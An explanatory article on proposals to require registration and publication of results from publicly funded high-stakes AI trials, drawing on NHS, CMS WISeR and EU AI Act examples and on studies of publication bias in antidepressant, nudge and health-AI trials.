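# Mandatory disclosure of results from publicly funded high-stakes AI trials

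## What a publicly funded high-stakes AI trial is and what disclosure would require

Governments pay for many tests of artificial intelligence on the people they serve. Hospitals try out software that reads scans, benefit offices test software that scores claims, and police forces and border agencies also run trials. The proposed mandatory disclosure would require whoever runs such a test to enter it in a public record before it starts and to publish the results whatever they show. The idea comes from medicine, where journal editors and then legislators imposed similar duties on clinical trials in the 2000s.

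Without such a rule, evaluations of publicly funded trials can go unreleased, as happened in England's National Health Service (NHS). Through its AI in Health and Care Award, the NHS paid for tests of 86 AI technologies. In *Health Services*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the health minister Stephenson (2024) put the cost at £123 million and the number of finished projects at 48. The NHS expected each project in the later phases to submit an evaluation a month after it ended. Stephenson said these evaluations "are not publicly released" and that officials would use them to decide policy and purchases.

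NHS England did publish some information. *AI in Health and Care Award winners* names the projects, and *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award* mentions 13 independent evaluations of the most advanced ones. For general readers, NHS England turned these into a guide to running evaluations, *Planning and implementing real-world artificial intelligence (AI) evaluations*, based on 13 evaluation plans and 4 interim results reports. The guide is little help to a hospital manager who wants to know whether a particular product worked. Some teams may have published their findings voluntarily, but nothing in the arrangement Stephenson described required them to.

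### What counts as an AI trial

An AI trial is a time-limited test of an AI system on real people or real cases, whether officials call it a pilot, a proof of concept or a demonstration. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance, has a programme called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, or WISeR, in which private companies use AI to judge whether Medicare should agree in advance to cover certain treatments. CMS calls it a "model". Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* calls it a demonstration, which began on 1 January 2026 and will run until the end of 2031. WISeR is an AI trial, though a long one at six years, because it has an end date and CMS set it up to try something new. Outsiders have had trouble getting information about it. The Electronic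 Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, asked for its testing and audit records in January 2026 and sued for them in March by filing its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026).

In laboratory benchmarking, by contrast, a developer runs the system on stored cases with known answers and counts how many it gets right. Nobody's treatment or benefit depends on the output, and the exercise cannot show how a tired nurse or a hurried caseworker will react to it. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. It excludes research and testing that developers do before a system goes on the market, but the text in the legal archive AGORA shows that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

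The Act's term, "testing in real-world conditions", is narrower than "AI trial". In the original wording, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, it means temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data and verify that the system conforms to the Act. A police force that borrows a finished product for three months to see whether it saves officers time is running an AI trial, but the trial seems to fall outside that definition because the force is not verifying conformity.

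Full deployment is at the other end, where an agency uses the system routinely, with no end date and no question it has set out to answer. A pilot can become full deployment without anyone deciding that it should, if the agency keeps extending it. Fixing an end date in advance is the simplest guard against this. Trials also include cases where a system runs silently on live files while staff decide without seeing its output. Such a run affects nobody, but it uses real cases and is often the best evidence of how the system would have performed.

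### Where the high-stakes line runs

A high-stakes domain is a field where an AI system's output can affect someone's health, liberty, income, legal status or access to public services. Lawmakers and officials have needed a more exact definition, and those in the European Union and the United States have approached it differently.

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in *Annex III* under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system counts only if it is used in one of these areas for "any of the purposes specified", according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Under essential services, for example, the list includes systems that judge whether someone qualifies for public benefits or health care, and systems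 that rank emergency calls. Under law enforcement, it includes lie detectors and tools that rate the reliability of evidence. The list excludes software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be. Diagnostic software mostly comes under the Act through the EU's product-safety laws instead, so Annex III by itself would miss many health trials.

AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision. The European Commission draws fine distinctions in its examples for border control. Software that scores a traveller's risk from personal history, travel patterns and watch lists is high-risk. Software that only writes neutral summaries of interviews for the file, with no credibility score,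 falls outside the entry on lie detectors.

The American test depends on the role of an AI system's output in a decision. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director to federal agencies, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on, for example, civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The memorandum lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, the allocation of care under public insurance, crime forecasting, risk assessments of foreign nationals and the detection of benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must justify that in writing. A human check on the output does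 not by itself exempt a system.

The "principal basis" test is hard to apply to trials, because a trial often sets out to measure how much weight staff give to the output. In WISeR a qualified clinician must review every denial, but EFF points to research in which AI recommendations often swayed the people who were supposed to be checking them. If a disclosure rule copied the American wording, an agency could keep a trial out of the record by declaring beforehand that the software only advises. A rule for systems whose output "can affect" people would prevent this, but it would also cover more trials. The choice matters because Vought already exempts pilots "of limited scale and duration" from the memorandum's minimum safeguards.

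### Who pays, and in what form

Public money reaches AI trials in several ways, and the funding route determines who holds the results and who could be required to publish them.

With a grant, the government gives a company, university or hospital money to test a product. The first phase of the NHS award provided up to £150,000 over six to twelve months. The funder can make publication a condition of the money, but the condition has to take effect early, because a company that has left the UK market has little reason to write up what happened. Patil and Stavropoulou (2026, *Beyond the pilot phase*) interviewed 18 people from 11 companies that two national schemes had funded to pilot AI in the NHS. Two of the companies had stopped working in the UK after the pilot and turned to other markets.

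In procurement, the agency buys a service, and the contract determines what either side may publish. CMS chose six companies for WISeR from 66 applicants, according to records EFF obtained, and pays them in proportion to the spending their decisions prevent.

A public body can also run the pilot in-house. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates a government-built AI tool that the department tried out from December 2024 to March 2025. It was published on 28 September 2026, about eighteen months after the trial ended. In-house tools can still rely on commercial software, though. CoPA, an AI assistant that two British police forces are piloting, draws on official police and legal guidance, but the College of Policing describes it as a self-contained version of OpenAI's software on Microsoft's cloud.

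A free loan, in which a vendor lets a police force or hospital use its system for some months at no charge, is the borderline case. The argument that taxpayers have bought the results is much weaker here, and there is no grant or payment to which a funder could attach conditions. But the public body still contributes staff time, records and, most importantly, the people on whom the vendor tests the system, who run the same risks whoever pays. The vendor may gain a reference customer and figures for its sales material. A rule that covered only paid trials would also give both sides a reason to set the price at zero. The AI Act does not settle whether a loan counts as public funding, but its definition of making a system available on the market covers supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

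### Four duties under one word

"Disclosure" can mean any of four duties. Each falls on the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial and for reporting it.

| Duty | What the sponsor hands over | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The trial's existence, design and planned outcomes | Everyone | Before the first data come in |
| Reporting to an authority | An evaluation, often a full one | The funder or regulator | After the trial ends |
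| Publishing summary results | Main outcome figures, participant numbers and harms | Everyone | By a deadline after the trial ends |
| Releasing data or code | Individual records, test cases, software | Everyone, or approved researchers | With the results or later |

Sponsors can meet any one of these without the others. The NHS award required reporting to an authority but not publication. Vought tells US agencies to release their custom-built AI code as open source where practicable, with exceptions for reasons such as security and contracts, but a reader could go through all of that code without learning whether a pilot had helped anybody. A company could publish accuracy figures and counts of harm while keeping its software private.

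An AI register is a public list of the AI systems that government bodies use. *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, by the British legal charity Public Law Project, recommends legally requiring public authorities to file reports with the UK's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A register entry can show that a system exists and what it is for, but it does not record what a trial set out to measure or what it found.

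### Why registration has to come first

Suppose a council wants to buy software that flags fraudulent benefit claims, and finds ten published pilots, eight of them favourable. If only those ten took place, the software worked in 80 per cent of pilots. If thirty more failed and went unpublished, it worked in 20 per cent. The council cannot tell from the ten reports which is true. To find out, it needs a complete list of trials, drawn up before anyone knew the results.

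Public Law Project has gathered more than fifty examples of automated tools in British government, but nobody knows how many there are in total. Most of the known uses of AI by public authorities came to light through laborious research, including freedom of information requests. By contrast, the names of the NHS award's projects are public, so an outsider can at least count the missing evaluations.

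Registering a trial's main outcome in advance also helps reveal outcome switching, in which a sponsor later replaces that outcome with one that came out better. Registration after the fact does not provide this protection.

Medicine adopted trial registration through its journals. Member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would consider trials starting on or after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* (Chong, Imberger and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,070 randomised trials presented at anaesthesiology's main annual meeting. Researchers had registered 21 per cent of them in advance and another quarter only after the trial had begun. The share registered in advance rose over the years. Many smaller journals had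 continued to publish unregistered trials.

The editors' rule was also limited because its only penalty was refusal to publish, which does not deter a sponsor that would rather not publish. The US Congress went further in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on the public database ClinicalTrials.gov and post summary results there. Journals would have similarly little influence over public AI pilots, because a council or border agency seldom needs a journal article. Pressure to disclose would therefore have to come from legislation or funders.

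### The case for a mandate and the case against

Supporters argue that the people affected by a trial often cannot opt out and that their taxes pay for it. They add that unpublished failures get repeated. Patil and Stavropoulou use the word "pilotitis" for needless repeat pilots that never lead to wider use, and the company staff they interviewed complained that evaluations were too weak to support wider adoption. Supporters also doubt that freedom of information law is enough, since EFF had to sue to get its roughly 1,000 pages on WISeR. Public Law Project argues more broadly that accountability and redress depend on transparency, so the duty to disclose belongs in statute.

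Opponents point first to cost. King (2024), in *If government is serious about digital transformation and AI*, calculates that £32 million of British funding for nearly 100 AI projects came to less than £350,000 each. A full evaluation could use up much of that, though King does not make this objection and wants every digital project evaluated. EU legislators have already conceded, in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that the compliance burden under the AI Act was "heavier than expected". Vendors worry about trade secrets, and might keep their best products away from public bodies. Police and fraud investigators fear that published error rates would teach people how to avoid detection. Registration may also fail to work even where it is compulsory. Chong and colleagues found a major unexplained discrepancy between registry and article in 48 per cent of the registered trials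 that reached a journal. AI pilots may fare worse, because developers often change the software halfway through.

These objections apply to some of the four duties more than others. Trade secrecy is mostly a concern about data and code, and cost mostly about evaluations. A registry entry made before any data exist can leave out how the software works and has no error rates to reveal, though a police force may still want to keep the trial secret.

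## Studies that trace unpublished results and measure the distortion

The council in the earlier example had ten pilot reports and did not know how many other pilots had taken place. Its problem is publication bias, the distortion of the published evidence that occurs when favourable studies are more likely to be published than others. Averaging the ten reports would not correct this, because the average would also leave out any unpublished pilots.

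To measure the distortion, researchers need an advance list of studies, which the council lacked. They check which studies were published, obtain the results of the rest, and compare the full set with the published part. Advance lists are rare, but researchers have found them in a drug regulator's files, a grant programme's archive and the records of two government units.

Other methods take less work because they need only the published studies. The best known is the funnel plot, a chart of each study's effect against its precision. The results of small studies vary widely by chance, so if nearly all the small studies show large benefits, some with disappointing results are probably missing. But funnel plots can fail to reveal unpublished trials, which is a good reason not to rely on them. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, none of the funnel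 plots of published trials for 12 drugs looks lopsided, although 23 of the 74 trials on the regulator's list had never been published.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

The regulator was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug must register with the FDA every trial it plans to use to support its application, and must say in advance how it will analyse the data. It later submits the results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own checks, so the FDA knows about the trials that failed.

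In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used these files to identify 74 placebo-controlled trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They searched databases for a journal article on each trial. When they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

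The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 3 were published as unsuccessful, and 11 were published in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed success. The articles therefore presented 48 of 51 trials (94 per cent) as successes, while the FDA had judged 38 of 74 (51 per cent) positive. More than a quarter of the patients had taken part in trials whose results never appeared in a journal.

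Turner and colleagues also measured how much selective reporting inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. They used a standardised effect size, the difference between the average outcomes on drug and placebo divided by the spread of outcomes among patients. It was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the complete FDA data, so the published figure was about a third too high. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, but the exaggeration matters to anyone weighing their benefit against side effects or price.

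According to the paper, the FDA's own data gave an effect size of 0.37 for the published trials. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and the way the articles reported their trials accounts for the other 0.04. In the 11 misleading articles, the trial had missed the main outcome its sponsor had set in advance, and the article presented a different, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the 11 omitted the original outcome's result. A rule that required publication but not registration would not address this misreporting.

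A changed outcome does not prove spin, though. In *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting*, Fleming, Koletsi and colleagues (2015) compared 137 randomised trials from five leading medical journals with their registry entries. The main outcome differed in 25 of them (18 per cent), but these trials were no more likely than the rest to report a significant result (48 against 49 per cent). The researchers acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to reveal a link, and it included only published trials. They also point out that a team may change an outcome for good reasons, such as advice from its data monitoring committee. Readers need to be told about the change and the reason for it.

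The 2008 study has some limits. The researchers decided for themselves which articles "conveyed" success. They looked only for articles about single trials, so a trial that appeared solely in a pooled analysis counted as unpublished. All 12 drugs had won approval, so the sample leaves out drugs that failed altogether, whose trials may have been even less likely to be published.

### The newer antidepressants

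*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA judged half the trials positive, and journals reported all 15 of those accurately. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47 per cent) were published as negative, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count. Effect sizes were inflated by 0.05, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs. Comparisons of trials before and after registration became compulsory are needed to tell whether it caused the improvement.

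The remaining bias came from two of the four drugs. For one of them, vilazodone, the FDA had seven trials, two positive and five negative. A reader of the journals, in almost exactly the council's position, would have found only the two positive ones.

The sponsor could have argued, however, that some of the unpublished trials tested too low a dose. Three of the five tested only doses of 20 milligrams or less, whereas the two successful trials tested 40. When Turner and colleagues restricted their analysis to doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation for the four drugs disappeared, with an effect size of 0.33 in both sets of data. They warn against reading too much into this, because the FDA approves the doses that did best, so restricting the analysis to those doses selects the successes again. A software vendor could similarly argue that a failed pilot tested an old version.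 The vendor might well be right, but buyers can judge the argument only if they know that the pilot took place.

### Null results that nobody writes up

The FDA files show that results went unpublished, but not whether companies did not submit them or journals rejected them. The difference matters for a disclosure rule, because better journal practices would not help if companies never submitted the reports.

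In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used the archive of TESS to compare published and unpublished studies. TESS is a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. In a typical experiment, one group of respondents sees a different picture or question wording from another group. TESS accepts fewer than a quarter of proposals and requires samples large enough to detect an effect. The unpublished studies had therefore passed the same quality check as the published ones, so the usual excuse that unpublished work is bad work does not apply.

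The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues determined the results of 221 and what became of them, partly by emailing the researchers behind more than 100 studies that had left no trace. They sorted the results by whether they supported the researchers' hypotheses.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
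| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

About 62 per cent of the strong results reached a journal, against 21 per cent of the null results. Most of this gap arose before any editor was involved, because researchers had written up 87 of the 91 strong results but fewer than half of the null ones. Among the results that were written up, strength made no significant difference to whether they were published.

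In 26 cases, authors explained by email why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, even where they found it interesting. Nine had prioritised other work. The last two cases are the most worrying. The researchers said their TESS experiment "didn't work out", then published papers supporting the same hypothesis with smaller and less representative samples, so only the weaker evidence reached the literature.

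Results went unpublished without any need for deceit, because people lost interest or guessed that nobody else would be interested. A pilot manager in a hospital or benefit office has even less reason than an academic to write up a disappointing result. Franco and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that funding agencies could penalize investigators who do not write up funded studies. Their study shows how strongly results affect publication, but not how far published effects are inflated, which also depends on the size of the studies.

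### Why small pilots exaggerate

Suppose an AI tool raises the share of claims a benefit office settles within a week from 50 to 52 per cent, a true improvement of 2 percentage points. A hundred offices each run a pilot comparing claims handled with and without the tool. Each pilot has a standard error of 4 points, meaning that chance alone typically moves its result about 4 points above or below the truth. With an outcome near 50 per cent, that standard error corresponds to about 310 claims in each group, so these are not tiny pilots.

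The offices publish only if the result is statistically significant in the tool's favour. The published average then follows in three steps.

1. By the usual convention, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here that means 1.96 × 4 = 7.84 points, so a pilot has to show almost four times the true gain before it counts.
2. The threshold lies 7.84 − 2 = 5.84 points above the true effect, which is 5.84 ÷ 4 = 1.46 standard errors. In a normal distribution, the chance of landing that far above the centre is 0.072. About 7 pilots in 100 will manage it.
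3. The average of those 7 is the true effect plus the standard error times a correction, which is the height of the normal curve at 1.46 divided by the area beyond it. This gives 2 + 4 × (0.137 ÷ 0.072), or about 9.6 points.

The council would therefore read seven honest, statistically significant reports with an average gain of 9.6 points, although the tool's true gain is 2. It would not see the 31 or so pilots in which the tool appeared, by chance, to make things worse. More reports of the same kind would not correct the error, because their average would also approach 9.6.

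Larger pilots shrink the problem quickly. The next table repeats the calculation with the same true gain of 2 points.

| Claims in each group | Standard error (points) | Pilots in 100 with a significant gain | Average gain in those pilots (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 4 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 1,250 | 2 | 17 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 52 | 2.8 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 98 | 2.0 |

The exaggeration occurs only when pilots are small and publication depends on their results. If all hundred offices published, their results would vary widely but centre on 2.

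### Government trials compared with published ones

Something similar has happened in government. A "nudge" is a small change in how an authority presents a choice, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid fine or a reminder to get vaccinated. It involves no ban or payment. Like many AI pilots, nudge trials test a cheap addition to an existing public service on the people who use it. More than 200 teams around the world now run these trials for governments, and their hopes were based partly on academic trials with impressive results.

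Two of these teams in the United States kept a record of every trial they ran, whatever the result. The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team has worked mainly with cities. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) used their complete records to compare 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 similar trials from academic journals. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what the authority hoped by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials, about one sixth as much.

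Small samples and selective publication may explain the gap. The median journal trial had 484 people in each treatment group, against about 10,000 in the government trials. Nine journal papers had a best result just above the threshold for significance and only two had one just below it, which suggests that some insignificant results went unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos fitted a statistical model to this pattern and estimated that a trial with no significant result was one tenth as likely to be published as a trial with one. Correcting for this lowered the average effect in the journal trials from 8.7 points to 3.9.

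On that basis, they attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Differences in the nudges tested explain most of the rest. For example, the journal trials used more face-to-face contact and dealt more often with environmental behaviour.

The 70 per cent figure is imprecise. It summarises two versions of the model, which gave 66 and 77 per cent with standard errors of 26 and 19 points, so the true share could be under half or nearly all. The 2020 draft by DellaVigna and Linos said that publication bias could account for the full difference. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines two other possible reasons for the disappointing results at scale, people's initial motivation and substitution, where a nudge shifts behaviour from one channel to another. Turner and colleagues could name each missing antidepressant trial, but nobody has a list of the missing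 academic nudge trials, so DellaVigna and Linos had to infer them. The two groups of trials they compared also tested different nudges.

DellaVigna and Linos's simulations are the most useful part of their study for AI pilots. They started with the modest effects in the government records and simulated running and publishing the trials as academics do. Small samples and the journals' filter together raised the average effect from 1.4 points to 3.4. With the filter but large samples, the average was 2.4, and with small samples but no filter, it stayed at 1.4, as the arithmetic above would suggest. In the benefit-office example, a filter that lets through all the significant gains and one in ten of the other pilots would leave the council with 16 or 17 reports and an average gain of 5 points. This is less distorted than publishing only successes, but still two and a half times the true average.

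There is a twist in the supplement by DellaVigna and Linos. Only 16 of the 126 government trials had become academic papers, and the pattern of results among them pointed to a filter about as strong as the one in the journals. Yet their average effect was 1.0 points, slightly below the 1.4 for the full set, not above it. Large samples and fairly uniform effects gave the filter little to work on. The simulation had suggested an average of 2.4 for trials of this kind, so even with the same interventions and the same agencies the size of the distortion was hard to predict. (Sixteen trials are not many, and the difference may be partly luck.)

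Expectations followed the published record. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials before seeing it. The median academic guessed 4.0 points, and the median practitioner in a nudge unit guessed 1.95. Some of that gap may reflect the practitioners' greater experience of running trials. Still, an official who buys AI tools based on published pilots is in the academics' position, without access to the unpublished results.

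The nudge units' experience also bears on the objection that disclosure is too burdensome. OES publishes the results of all its trials and more recently has posted its analysis plans for each project. Staff at the two units reported that analysis and writing up took an average of about two months per trial, compared with nearly eight for the academics, who were writing journal articles. Public bodies can evidently keep a full record of their trials routinely, at least when a specialist team runs them and the outcome is a simple yes or no. An AI pilot in a hospital, with several outcomes and software that changes, would take more work.

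### How far the figures carry over to AI

These figures vary too much for any of them to serve as an estimate for AI or to be subtracted from the results of a published AI pilot. Within one class of drugs, judged by one regulator, the share of trials without published results ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67 per cent for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. The published effect was about a third too high for the older antidepressants and about a fifth too high for the newer ones. For nudges, the effect published in journals was more than twice the true effect, by the model's estimate.

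The size of the distortion depends on how large the pilots are, how much the tools' real effects vary and how strongly results influence publication. AI pilots may differ from drug trials and nudge studies on all three. Chance can easily inflate the results of a pilot in a single hospital ward, but it has little effect on one that covers hundreds of thousands of claims. A pilot with no comparison group has no significance test to pass, and its publication may depend instead on whether a manager liked the tool or the vendor wants to quote the figures. That selection could be weaker than the journals' or much stronger.

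If a funder publishes none of its evaluations, as with the NHS award, the public learns nothing but is not misled. Distortion begins when someone releases only the favourable results, and companies that do well in a pilot have an obvious motive to do so. A voluntary system might therefore leave buyers worse informed about a product than no publication would.

Turner and colleagues and DellaVigna and Linos measured benefits rather than harms. Turner's group lists this as a limitation in its 2022 antidepressant study, and adds that it had earlier found that reports of serious adverse events in the older trials were often incomplete. In policing or welfare, the most important figure may be the number of people the system wrongly flagged, and the nudge and TESS data don't show how often sponsors omit such figures.

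The direction of the error is more certain than its size. In all three fields, successful results were more likely to be published, even though the incentives were quite different. Drug companies had sales at stake, while the TESS researchers had little to lose except time. Someone who expects AI pilots to be an exception would need to show that most of them are large, or that sponsors publish bad results as readily as good ones. Checking the second point requires a complete list of pilots, which is hardly available anywhere outside health care. Some health care AI trials are registered, and researchers have begun to trace their results.

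## Studies that follow registered AI trials in health care to their results

Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to search ClinicalTrials.gov and found 8,532 AI studies registered by the end of April 2026. Academic and other non-profit institutions sponsored 83 per cent of them.

Not all of these studies count as AI trials. Rokach classed 3,259 of them as retrospective validation, in which researchers run software on existing data. The list also misses some real trials, because many hospitals introduce language tools as "quality improvement", which needs no registration.

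Rokach counted the studies but did not look for their results. Two other groups did, for studies up to the end of 2023.

### Results within three years

Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, searched a full copy of the ClinicalTrials.gov database for AI terms and kept the 842 studies that had started and finished between 2010 and 2023. They checked whether each study's sponsor had posted summary results on the registry, then searched PubMed and Scopus for journal articles using the study's registration number. They counted an article only if it mentioned AI and appeared after data collection for the study's main outcome had ended, and they excluded protocols and reviews.

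The fairest figures come from the 316 studies that finished before 2021, because their sponsors had at least three years to report results. Of these, 136 were trials in the strict sense, meaning researchers assigned people to an intervention, and 74 of those assigned them at random. The other 180 studies were observational, meaning researchers only recorded what happened.

| Finished before 2021 | Studies | Results on ClinicalTrials.gov | Journal article | Either |
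|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 316 | 22 (7%) | 52 (16%) | 65 (21%) |
| Trials only | 136 | 15 (11%) | 34 (25%) | 41 (30%) |
| Randomised trials only | 74 | 9 (12%) | 23 (31%) | 27 (36%) |

Even for randomised trials, which take the most effort and give the best evidence, Maru and colleagues found no results for 47 out of 74. Slow writing explains only part of this, because three quarters of the older studies that had reached a journal by early 2024 had done so within 892 days, well inside the limit. The share of studies published in a journal within three years of finishing did rise, from 9 per cent of those that finished in 2018 to 22 per cent of those that finished in 2020.

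Larger trials were also more likely to be published. Across all the completed trials, 31 per cent of those with more than 1,000 participants were published in a journal within three years, compared with 17 per cent of the smaller ones. Selective publication does the most damage when trials are small, as in the benefit-office example.

The breakdown by sponsor covers all 842 studies, including recent ones that had not yet had three years. The percentages are therefore too low, but they still allow a rough comparison between sponsors.

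| Lead sponsor | Studies | Results on ClinicalTrials.gov | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 340 | 4 (1%) | 42 (12%) |
| University | 259 | 22 (8%) | 39 (15%) |
| Company | 146 | 10 (7%) | 20 (14%) |
| Non-profit organisation | 44 | 6 (14%) | 8 (18%) |
| Government | 18 | 2 (11%) | 3 (17%) |

Companies reported results about as often as universities and more often than hospitals. Government bodies led too few studies for their percentages to be reliable.

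Posting of results in registries varied much more by place and legal status than journal publication did. Sponsors posted results for 14 per cent of the North American studies and 1 per cent of the European ones, but similar shares reached a journal, at 16 and 14 per cent. Sponsors also posted results for 24 per cent of the studies of FDA-regulated products and 4 per cent of the others. This is weak evidence that the American reporting law had some effect on posting, because the groups differ in other ways. Even 24 per cent is a low rate.

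### Why a second count came out differently

In *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched ClinicalTrials.gov and its European Union counterpart for studies in which AI was the intervention itself. They found 3,710, of which 1,106 were complete. Only 101 of the completed studies (9 per cent) had posted results, and 380 (34 per cent) had journal articles.

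He and colleagues looked for articles on all 3,710 studies, finished or not, but calculated the 34 per cent by dividing the 380 studies with articles by the 1,106 completed ones. Some of the 380 may have been unfinished when their articles appeared, so at most 34 per cent of completed studies had an article, judging by those the search found. Dividing by 3,710 gives 10 per cent, which is too harsh, since most of those studies had no record of completion.

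The two counts also differ because the groups used different rules. Maru's group set a three-year deadline, while He's group set none and so could count results reported later. Maru's group also included studies that used AI only as a method of analysis. It searched for registration numbers in titles, abstracts and PubMed's registration field, so it would have missed an article that gave the number only in its main text, unless the sponsor had linked the article to the registry entry.

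Both groups used registration numbers to match studies with articles, and many articles don't have one. He and colleagues also searched 28,248 publications on AI in clinical settings for registration numbers and found one in 1,863 of them, or 6.6 per cent. Most of the others probably broke no rule, because a study of stored scans does not need registration. But some will have been reports of registered trials, and both counts would treat those trials as unpublished. This may be why AI trials seem to report results so much less often than medical trials in general. In *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, 58 per cent of trials had reported within two years, but the researchers searched for articles by hand.

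Counting preprints, the unreviewed drafts that computer scientists often prefer to journals, would raise the share of the 842 studies with any results only from 17.7 to 18.6 per cent. Maru and colleagues found just eight studies that had a preprint and nothing else.

Other errors make the record look better than it is. Trials that were neither registered nor published are missing from both counts, as are trials whose sponsors never marked them as complete. An earlier survey, *Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Clinical Trials in the Field of Healthcare* (Wang, Xiu and colleagues, 2022), found that 173 of 1,725 AI studies had a status of "unknown". If a disclosure deadline ran from "completion", a sponsor could avoid it by not updating the registry entry. A deadline that ran from the planned end date, with extensions on request, would be harder to avoid.

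Registration can also come too late to be useful. He et al. counted 181 articles that appeared within a year of the trial's start date, which is very little time to recruit patients, finish a trial and get through peer review. They suspect that some teams registered afterwards because a journal asked for a registration number.

### What the articles left out

For 26 trials, He and colleagues had both registry results and at least one article, which gave them 28 pairs to compare. No pair agreed completely. The registry entries contained 309 outcomes in total, and the articles contained 110.

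An article counted as selective if it reported fewer outcomes than the registry did. Of the 28 articles, 15 were selective about secondary outcomes (measures other than the main one) and 15 about adverse events (harm to patients during the trial). Only 2 left out a main outcome, and 4 reported more main outcomes than the registry did.

The number of omitted outcomes does not show whether the articles hid bad results. To show that the articles favoured good news, He and colleagues would have had to compare the share of favourable secondary outcomes in each source, but too much was missing in 26 of the 28 pairs. An author with a word limit may drop secondary outcomes whatever they show. Missing harms are harder to excuse, because a buyer would want to know about them however short the article. He and colleagues could compare the rate of adverse events in only 7 of the pairs.

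The 28 pairs are also a poor sample of AI trials, because they come from sponsors who reported in both places and are probably more careful than most.

Still, if a disclosure rule let sponsors publish only a journal article, readers would, on this evidence, get about a third of the outcomes in a registry entry. He and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the systematic reviews and meta-analyses on clinical AI used only publication databases, not trial registries.

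### Most published trials are positive

Reviews of published randomised trials of medical AI have found mostly favourable results. The newest, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), included 54 trials from a search up to January 2026 and classed 40 (74 per cent) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. An earlier and larger review, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), covered 86 trials, of which 70 (81 per cent) had a favourable main result. The 70 include five trials that set out only to show that AI was no worse than usual care.

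Ceccarelli and colleagues give Han's figure as 73.4 per cent instead of 81, and argue that the match with their own strengthens confidence in the result. The match adds little, because both groups collected only trials with reported results, and only 15 of Ceccarelli's 54 came out after Han's search ended. Ceccarelli's group did search ClinicalTrials.gov, but they kept only the entries with posted results, which excluded trials that never reported. Han and colleagues warn that publication bias is likely.

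Maru and colleagues followed 74 randomised trials, of which 27 had reported results. If 20 of those 27 (74 per cent) were favourable, the success rate across all 74 trials could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if all 47 missing trials failed, to 91 per cent, if they all succeeded.

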